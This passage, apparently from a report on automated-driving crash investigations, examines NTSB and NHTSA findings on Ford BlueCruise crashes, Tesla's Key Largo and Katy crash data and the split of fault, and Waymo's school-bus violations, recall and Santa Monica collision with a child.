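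That inference assumes the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's stored map still listed the limit as 55 mph, and at that limit the function would have allowed 75 mph. The car recorded neither the limit it was using nor whether the function was on. The criticism of Ford holds either way, because Ford had either let the driver leave the function off or let the function permit 72 mph in a work zone.

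The uncertainty matters more for the remedy. If Ford had only made the function compulsory, the car could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph, or at its actual speed if the camera had missed the signs. A useful change would also need a smaller tolerance and a correct speed limit. The NTSB asked Ford for "appropriate speed tolerances". It did not expressly ask Ford to make the function compulsory, although it criticised Ford in one of its findings for leaving it optional.

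### "No quality defects or equipment failures"

According to ArcaMax, Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol impairment was a key factor. In a press release, NTSB (2026) criticised the driver monitoring, the speed settings and drivers' ability to turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

Both can be right, because they answer different questions. A part fails when it does not do what its designers specified. The cruise control that did not respond to the stopped cars, the timer that restarted after 0.2 seconds and the 20 mph tolerance all worked as Ford had specified, and the NTSB objects to the specification. Cruise had to recall software that had also worked as designed, so working as designed does not by itself settle whether a product is defective.

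NHTSA, not the NTSB, makes that decision. In January 2025 it opened a defect investigation into Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). The investigation covers about 129,000 cars.

Ford's statement goes too far in two places. The San Antonio car's recording module failed to record the crash, which looks like an equipment failure, though it did not cause the collision. The Ford driver there showed no sign of drinking, so while alcohol may explain why the Honda was in the road, it does not explain why the Ford hit it.

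Some of the NTSB's criticisms have little to do with these crashes. Ford lets drivers turn off emergency braking, but neither driver had done so, and removing that option would not have changed either crash. The option is a latent condition that could matter in another crash. The agency also credited Ford with limiting hands-free driving to approved highways and monitoring drivers' eyes, which it had urged other carmakers to do after earlier crashes.

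### Why Ford did not know

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The Philadelphia car had tried to phone the emergency services within seconds of the crash, and Ford's systems received data from that call, which showed that the airbags had deployed but not whether BlueCruise was on.

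NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automation. By the NTSB's account of its current terms, a company must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these applies:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital
- the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist
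- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Since June 2025 the company has had five days to report a crash after learning of it. Before that, it had one day for the most serious crashes. A carmaker that never learns of a crash does not have to report it, and no federal rule, including those on event data recorders, requires a car to record whether partial automation was on or to send that information to its maker. In both investigations, the NTSB needed Ford's help and special tools to read the data. Without them, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that the cars were using BlueCruise.

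The reports NHTSA receives are therefore lopsided. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its crashes from data the cars sent back. Ford listed such data as the source for two, and the description of one of those says that the driver reported it. Teslas may also crash more often in this mode, or their drivers may use it more, but the counts cannot show either, because a carmaker that collects more data will report more crashes. The same problem affects any crash rate calculated for BlueCruise. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with it, but nobody has a full count of the crashes over those miles.

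### The recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to notify their makers of reportable crashes, record what the automation was doing, and monitor drivers better. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines. It asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new cars, keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use, and tighten the speed tolerance. In letters on 14 April, it requested replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026).

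The NTSB had first asked for recording rules in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA later planned to consider adding such data to its recorder rules, but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB closed the 2017 requests as unacceptably handled and replaced them with the new request, which it graded "Open—Unacceptable Response" from the start. Since 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new car models to store the state of the car's safety and accident-avoidance systems before a crash, so the obstacle does not seem to be technical.

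Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that Ford has meanwhile announced a second generation of BlueCruise. It is meant to drive from a highway's entrance ramp to its exit ramp, including merges and interchanges, while the driver still supervises.

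## Key Largo and Katy: what Tesla's crash data showed about driver and software

Tesla's cars can send the company a detailed record within minutes of a serious crash, so Tesla often has better evidence than the police. Ford, by contrast, learned of one of its fatal crashes from an internet forum. Records from Tesla's cars changed views of who was responsible for two deaths, one in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and one in Katy, Texas, in 2026. The victims' lawyers didn't get the Key Largo data for more than five years, and it became central to their case against Tesla. Tesla published some of the Katy data within days, and it suggested that the driver was responsible.

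Both cars had partial automation, and both drove straight on where the road ended at a T-junction.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on a mostly unlit two-lane road using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. Autopilot had a 45 mph limit on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

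The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the two sides mostly agreed on. McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign. He knew that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

Tesla had evidence that McGee was a risky user. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car imposed a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on this drive. He often cancelled them by shifting into park and back into drive.

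### How the data disappeared and came back

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a single file, called a snapshot, and sends it to the company. The Key Largo snapshot held sensor video, traffic from the car's internal network and event data recorder readings, and the car uploaded it within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

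Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, about two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other was the Autopilot computer. A technician copied data from the first and told the investigator the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data on the day of the visit. Switching it on could have started a software update and overwritten the snapshot.

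The victims' lawyers asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, found camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had produced all the data it had, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

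That summer the lawyers got the two computers back from the highway patrol. Their expert witness on the data was Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, but Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker known as greentheonly found the snapshot. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the hacker objected and worked from an exact copy of its contents. Within minutes he found the data, which had been marked for deletion, and the server's confirmation that Tesla had received them. He used the data to make a video of what the car had detected and the path it had planned. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

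The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer admitted to being "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. In another Florida case over a death, a judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded orders to produce documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Those documents were testing records, so the finding is weak evidence about the Key Largo snapshot.

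### What the car had detected

The table combines the agreed facts with distances from the hacker's video. The times of the two alerts come from the court order, and the other times are based on an assumed steady speed of 62 mph, or 91 feet per second.

| Seconds before impact | Distance (feet) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | | A visual alert warns that cruise control will not brake |
| 11 | 1,000 | McGee could have seen the junction by now |
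| 3.8 | 350 | Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 1.9 | 170 | The video shows a vehicle detected |
| 1.65 | 150 | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert, recording no reason |
| 1.3 | 116 | The video shows a pedestrian detected |

The car also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. It gave no audible warning of any of these and did not brake, and the video showed it planning a path through the Tahoe.

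Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both claims can be true, and the distances help show how much each failure mattered.

On dry paving, a car braking at 0.9 g from 62 mph needs about 143 feet to stop. Full braking when the software detected the Tahoe at 170 feet could have prevented the crash, with about 0.3 seconds to spare. If braking had begun only when the software detected the pedestrian, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 27 mph. At 45 mph, the car would have needed only 75 feet and could have stopped in either case. McGee's extra speed removed most of the spare stopping distance an automatic system would have had.

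A warning would have helped only if McGee had time to sit up, understand it and brake. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late. A warning at 350 feet would have given him about 2.3 seconds to react, which is within the two to three seconds that Exponent allowed a human driver at night in the Cruise case. Whether a warning could have saved Benavides Leon therefore depends heavily on the radar detection, which the plaintiffs asserted in a motion but the video does not establish.

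Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that its emergency braking and collision warning covered only vehicles in the car's own lane, approached from behind. The Tahoe was side-on, beyond the end of the road. Tesla said that reacting to objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, the same concern that led to Uber's braking delay and Ford's rule on stationary vehicles. It also said it had tested the top-rated 2019 cars with driver assistance and found none that could have avoided the crash. Moore, for the plaintiffs, never firmly claimed that the emergency braking should have come on. The two sides also disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled it.

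Under the counterfactual test, the data support the claim that a car designed to brake for such objects could have prevented the crash, but they don't establish that a carmaker in 2019 should have built one.

### How the jury divided the fault

The plaintiffs argued that the design had three defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads that Tesla's own manual ruled out.
- It checked that a driver's hands were on the wheel, but not where the driver was looking.
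- Its emergency braking ignored hazards outside the lane.

They also claimed that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Under Florida law, a design is judged by what ordinary consumers would expect and by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, given the technology available when the company made the product.

The first two alleged defects are harder to connect to the crash than the third. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if Autopilot had been unavailable. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. As for monitoring, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. Tesla took this as proof that he was in control, but he was looking at the floor, so it also shows that a hands-on-wheel check reveals little about a driver's attention.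 Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

Judge Bloom let the case go to a jury, finding enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She also held that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, who was not a defendant because he had settled separately.

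News reports put the verdict at either $329 million, as in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, or $243 million. The higher figure is $129 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, and the lower figure is Tesla's share of that total. Tesla owes 33 percent of the compensation, with $19.5 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It owes all the punitive damages because they punish its own conduct.

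Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the verdict punishes a company for offering one safety technology without adding others, and will discourage carmakers from offering any. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in early August.

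### What 33 percent means

A percentage can measure a cause when the contributions add up. If one factory puts two tonnes of waste into a river and another puts in one, the second is the source of a third of the waste. The causes of the Key Largo crash do not add up this way. McGee would have prevented all of the harm by watching the road, and the car would have prevented all of it by braking at 170 feet, so neither cause accounts for a third or two-thirds of the harm.

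The percentage expressed how much of the legal responsibility Tesla should bear compared with McGee, not a one-in-three chance that Tesla's design was a cause. Before the jury could give Tesla any share, it had to find on the balance of probabilities that the design was a cause. The size of the share depended on what Tesla and McGee each owed other people and how far each fell short, which vehicle logs don't record.

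Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla's handling of the snapshot data showed "consciousness of guilt". A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Nobody outside the jury room knows whether it changed the percentages. But Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not have helped cause the crash, so if the dispute raised Tesla's share, that share partly reflected something other than causation.

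The NTSB does not assign percentages to causes. In the San Antonio crash, it ranked the Ford driver's failure to respond above the car's, but did not say by how much. It can also add a factor, such as a confusing junction, without reducing the others. A jury's shares of fault must total 100 percent, so any fault it assigned to whoever designed the junction would reduce McGee's or Tesla's share.

Fault percentages are useful for dividing damages, and in the Key Largo case each point was worth $1.29 million. They are much less useful to an engineer, who cannot tell from Tesla's 33 percent share whether the jury objected to the monitoring, the permitted roads, the braking or the warnings. Tesla used this uncertainty to seek a new trial, arguing that the verdict could not stand if the evidence failed to support all of those theories.

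### Katy: a finding about a pedal

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The speed limit on the street, which runs through a housing area, was 30 mph, and the car was going faster than 70. The driver, who had minor injuries, told police that he had the self-driving software on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is partial automation despite its name.

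Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on social media within days. He wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%", had reached 73 mph, and still had the pedal down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), appeared on 15 July and matched his account of the pedal. It also states that the driver had engaged the software. The driver's statement to the police could therefore have been true but misleading about what was controlling the car's speed.

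The Katy report does not name a cause. It describes its information as preliminary and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nevertheless told readers that, according to the NTSB, the driver had caused the crash and the software had not. In its preliminary report on an earlier Tesla crash in Texas, NTSB (2021) warned that "no conclusions about the cause" should be drawn from the report.

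The main unanswered question is why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, had a medical emergency, or pressed it deliberately. The police noted that he was not drunk. He probably held it down for more than a moment, because even a car accelerating at 1 g takes about two seconds to get from 30 to 73 mph. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. His reason for pressing the pedal matters to that case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness.

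The report also leaves open what the software was doing. It does not say when the override began, or whether the car had just done something that made the driver reach for a pedal. It also does not say whether the car kept steering after the driver pressed the accelerator, as the car at Key Largo did, or whether it detected the end of the road or the house, or gave a warning. These details could reveal a contributing factor in the design even if investigators find that the driver's action was the probable cause. Investigators could ask, for example, why the car allowed full throttle towards a house when its software had the speed limit. A driver sometimes needs full power to escape danger, so limiting it would also carry risks.

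Covering Katy wrote that the NTSB's findings "independently corroborate" Tesla's. The report does not support "independently", because it says only that the data came from the vehicle, not who extracted or interpreted them, and Tesla is a party to the investigation. NHTSA is also examining the crash, in one of 46 special investigations it has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance technology in a decade, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

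### What crash recorders leave out

An ordinary event data recorder can supply the main facts of the Katy finding. It stores speed, braking, accelerator position, seat-belt and airbag data, and the change of speed in the impact. American rules do not require carmakers to fit a recorder, but any they do fit must store a minimum set of data, and the carmaker must make a tool for reading it commercially available. The original rule required two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a requirement of ten readings a second for 20 seconds.

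The data that a recorder must store do not include the software's perception and planning, such as the objects it detected and the path it chose. At Key Largo, those data alone would have shown a car going 62 mph with the accelerator pressed, which would have implicated the driver much as the Katy data do. The plaintiffs needed the snapshot to show that the car had also detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian.

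United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can drive themselves within a lane, requires a second kind of recorder, called a "data storage system for automated driving". It logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides it. The log is meant to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, and it does not have to include images or detected objects. European Union countries and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not. The regulation also does not cover partial automation, so adopting it would not create the recording requirement the NTSB asked for after the Ford crashes.

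A similar log for partial automation would help, but a single entry for "on" or "off" would not have been enough in either Tesla case. The Katy driver had switched the software on and then overridden it. At Key Largo, the two sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged but disputed which functions were working. A useful log would record steering, speed control and emergency braking separately. To explain the software's decisions, it would also need to record the detected objects and the planned path. Tesla's 2019 car already saved enough data to reconstruct both, so the main obstacle for the plaintiffs was getting access to it.

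### Who can read the data

After a Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the car stored its data in a format only the company could read, so the NTSB depended on Tesla's help. Tesla helped, but it also published details suggesting the driver had ignored warnings. The NTSB said it was "unhappy" about the release, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company would always release critical safety data immediately, according to another Fortune (2018) article.

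Tesla released data quickly after the Katy crash but not after the one at Key Largo. Even in Katy, the post quoted in the press covered the pedal and the speed but not what the cameras had detected. Tesla maintains that the Key Largo snapshot helped its defence, and the judge did not find that it had hidden the file on purpose, so the two cases do not prove that it publishes only what suits it, but they show that outsiders had little way to check. The Florida police had the Autopilot computer for years without knowing what was on it, and the plaintiffs succeeded only because the deleted file could still be recovered. The hacker who found it told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

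## Austin and Santa Monica, 2025 and 2026: Waymo's school-bus violations and a struck child

Between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, driverless Waymo taxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, 24 times, according to the school district's count reported in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Nobody is known to have been hurt. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl near her school, causing minor injuries.

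In the Tesla cases, the evidence about the software came from the company's own records. Austin's school district had independent evidence from cameras it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to film passing cars. It could also compare many similar incidents in which the same automated driving system was driving.

### From the first video to the recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The first incident to attract attention was in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car pulled out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an evaluation, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA thought earlier incidents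 were likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta video led the Austin district to check its own footage. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo passing them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that Waymo later blamed; it reached most cars in mid-September |
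| 17 October | NHTSA opens its evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin district, now counting 19 violations, tells Waymo to stop driving during bus hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo passes another Austin bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes an Austin bus after consulting a remote assistant |
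| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. In 2026, when a fault could let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo did restrict where and when they ran while it was still developing a remedy, according to NHTSA. Unlike a software fix, such a restriction protects people even if the engineers don't understand the fault well enough to remove it.

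### The fix as a test of Waymo's explanation

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of long-standing software features, which kept the car from obstructing "priority vehicles" such as school buses, and the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

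A learned component usually predicts what other road users will do, though Waymo did not say whether one did here. The fix prioritized staying still for a bus with flashing lights over getting out of another vehicle's way, and did not depend on making the predictions more accurate.

A fix like this is a counterfactual test on real roads. If the cars passed buses because the software prioritized getting out of the way, they should stop passing them once it no longer does. The result is clear only if every car has the new software, nothing else relevant changes, and someone counts violations the same way before and after.

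Waymo's fix did not meet the second condition, because the same update included other improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses. Even if the violations had stopped, that alone would not have shown which change stopped them. Uber's revised software raised the same problem after the Tempe crash.

The first apparent failures of the fix are also weak evidence that it didn't work. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers cited five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some or all of the five cars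 may still have had the old software.

The 1 December violation is much better evidence because every car had the fix by then. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, a school police official said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it.

### What the recurrences show

The later violations show that the fix was not enough to stop the cars from passing buses, but Waymo's explanation may still have been correct. The fault it described may have been one of several causes, or the fix may have worked only in some situations.

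The explanation may never have covered every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, but the district had counted 19 violations since school started on 19 August. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May, according to Education Week (2026). The August release cannot have caused violations that happened before it was installed, but neither set of public figures includes enough dates to show how many of those there were.

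Koopman, who re-examined the Cruise crash, thinks the behaviour would be awkward for Waymo whether it was old or new. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks why the company did not find or fix it if it had been there all along. If it was new, Waymo's testing had missed it, and the cars had driven their millions of safe miles on different software.

The Austin counts are weak evidence that violations became less frequent after the fix. The cars committed about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November, and then five more by mid-January. At the old rate, they would have committed about eight in that period, excluding about three weeks of school holidays. If violations occur independently, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer even if the fix had done nothing.

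In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed the test. Testing in a car park is a good way to check whether the software detects a stop arm, but it may not reproduce a fault that depends on the software's predictions about surrounding traffic.

NHTSA's inquiry of November 2026, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete on 17 November 2025. That does not mean the cars got worse, because the period after the fix may have been longer, the cars may have met more buses, and more people were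 looking for violations. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out a rate.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not check this claim. The claim is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the incidents after the November fix happened before March. A later software change might have worked where the November fix did not. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence that the problem was fixed than a lack of violations would be.

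Records of what the software computed in each incident would be better evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version, the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users in each incident. Records showing that a car predicted it was in the bus's way and then planned to move would directly support Waymo's explanation. If a car passed a bus without making that prediction, the violation had another cause.

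### What happened on 12 January

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one recurrence. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction.

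1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.
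7. A car that had been behind the Waymo also passed.

The NTSB does not make clear whether the Waymo sent its question before or after the first three cars passed, though Shepardson writes that the passing cars prompted the question.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the automated system information or advice, but the system remains the driver. Still, the agent's answer seems to be why the car moved, since the car had been waiting and drove off after receiving it. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would probably have kept waiting.

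How much the software contributed depends on whether it correctly recognised the lights and stop arms, and the published facts are consistent with either possibility. If it recognised them but let the agent's answer override them, Waymo could require the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm, whatever the agent says. If it could not tell whether the signals were on, the failure began with detection, and the agent was a safeguard that did not work.

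The procedure allowed one wrong "No" to send the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have held up traffic. Waymo could therefore have required a second agent to confirm a "No", or made the car wait until the bus folded in its arms. It is harder to judge whether the agent was careless, because the NTSB has not said what images the agent received, how long the agent had to look at them, or what instructions Waymo had given. The three cars that passed on the near side of the bus could have briefly blocked the Waymo's view.

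In Reason's terms, the agent's mistake is an active failure, and the rule that let the mistake move the car is a latent condition. After the Cruise crash, Koopman argued that a car that may have hit someone should wait for a human to look before it moves. But a human check can also release a car that had correctly stopped, as happened in Austin. On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the Austin incident, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the criteria by which the car or an agent could decide to pass a stopped bus.

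Waymo's recall report did not mention remote assistance, so the January violation seems to have had at least partly a different cause from the fault the company had fixed. The two may still be connected, because a car that had waited for the bus would not have needed remote assistance, and the NTSB has not explained why this one requested it.

The Waymo's violation was no less dangerous for the fact that five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus. It may have contributed to the last human driver's violation, because the car behind could not have followed the Waymo if the Waymo had stayed in its lane, though that driver could have changed lanes. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year, nearly all by human drivers. Comparing that number with Waymo's means little without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to report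 for its cars. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The child in Santa Monica was on her way to school. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north along 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed into the Waymo's path, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

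The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit the girl near its right headlight. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the braking but gives no impact speed. The car stopped almost at once. Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, it then stayed where it was until a remote agent, who had also called 911, directed it to the kerb.

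Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. It did not publish the calculation. If both braked equally hard from 17 mph, the difference in impact speed comes from reaction time, with the modelled human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later than the car.

Waymo did not name the model, but it was probably the one in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). That model represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the hazard, with response times taken from people whose eyes were on the road when the conflict arose. This is a demanding standard in one way, since many real drivers are tired or looking at a phone. But how demanding it is depends on the model's settings, which Waymo varies between conflicts with other vehicles and conflicts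 with pedestrians and cyclists. The method covers only "responder-only" situations, in which someone else creates the conflict and the car has to react.

That last assumption excludes anything a driver might have done before the girl appeared. In *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

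### How much a lower speed would have helped

Koopman's argument can be put into numbers. By the braking formula used for the Tempe crash, the distance the car covered while braking is proportional to *v₀*² − *v*². With the same reaction time and the same braking, a car could therefore have stopped within that distance from any starting speed up to

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

A Waymo driving at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance in front of it. The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash site. A driver with the modelled human's slower reactions would have had to be driving at about 12 to 14 mph to stop in time. The girl had also crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so she might have got clear if it had arrived even slightly later.

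This shows that the Waymo's speed passes the counterfactual test even if Waymo's comparison is entirely correct. It does not prove that the car was going too fast, since it was well under the limit and a small change in speed can make a difference in almost any crash with a low impact speed. Waymo's comparison changes the driver but keeps the speed and situation the same. It can help a regulator decide whether replacing human drivers would reduce injuries, but it cannot identify what caused this injury because it leaves out the choices Waymo could have made differently, such as how fast its cars drive past a queue outside a school.

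NHTSA's inquiry covers some of those choices. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency said it would investigate whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" and examine its intended behaviour around schools at drop-off times. The NTSB can also look at how the school manages its drop-off and why a child was getting out in a queue of traffic.

### Finding causes across a fleet

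The Santa Monica crash is a single event, like most of the cases so far, but in Austin investigators can compare hundreds or thousands of encounters between the same software and a stopped bus. If the cars pass stopped buses far more often after a software release than before it, the release is a likely cause, even if nobody can fully reconstruct any one incident.

Waymo installed the November fix gradually, which allowed an even better comparison. For twelve days, some Waymos had the new software while others still had the old version. Comparing how the two groups behaved at buses in the same city in the same week would have ruled out most other explanations, such as the weather, the school calendar or more vigilant camera operators. Waymo has the records to make this comparison but did not include it in its recall report. A group of cars this size might have met too few buses in that time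 to give a clear result.

Where violations are reported also depends partly on which school buses have cameras. Austin's violations are well documented because its buses have them, whereas Atlanta's schools depended more on people who happened to see a violation, as Koopman notes.

In a smaller case from Texas, a recall covered only some of the behaviour under investigation. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, the cars moved into the path of other vehicles when changing lanes, failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles. The recall notice covers software that may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a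 safe distance.

That description fits the lane-changing crashes well, but it does not obviously fit a car hitting a stationary object in front of it. If lane-changing crashes continue after the update, that will be evidence against Avride's remedy, but further crashes with stationary objects will show little about it, because they may have had a different cause all along. All 16 cars also had a safety monitor in the driver's seat who did not prevent the crash. A complete explanation would have to account for the monitors' role, which the software update does not test.

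### Where the inquiries stand

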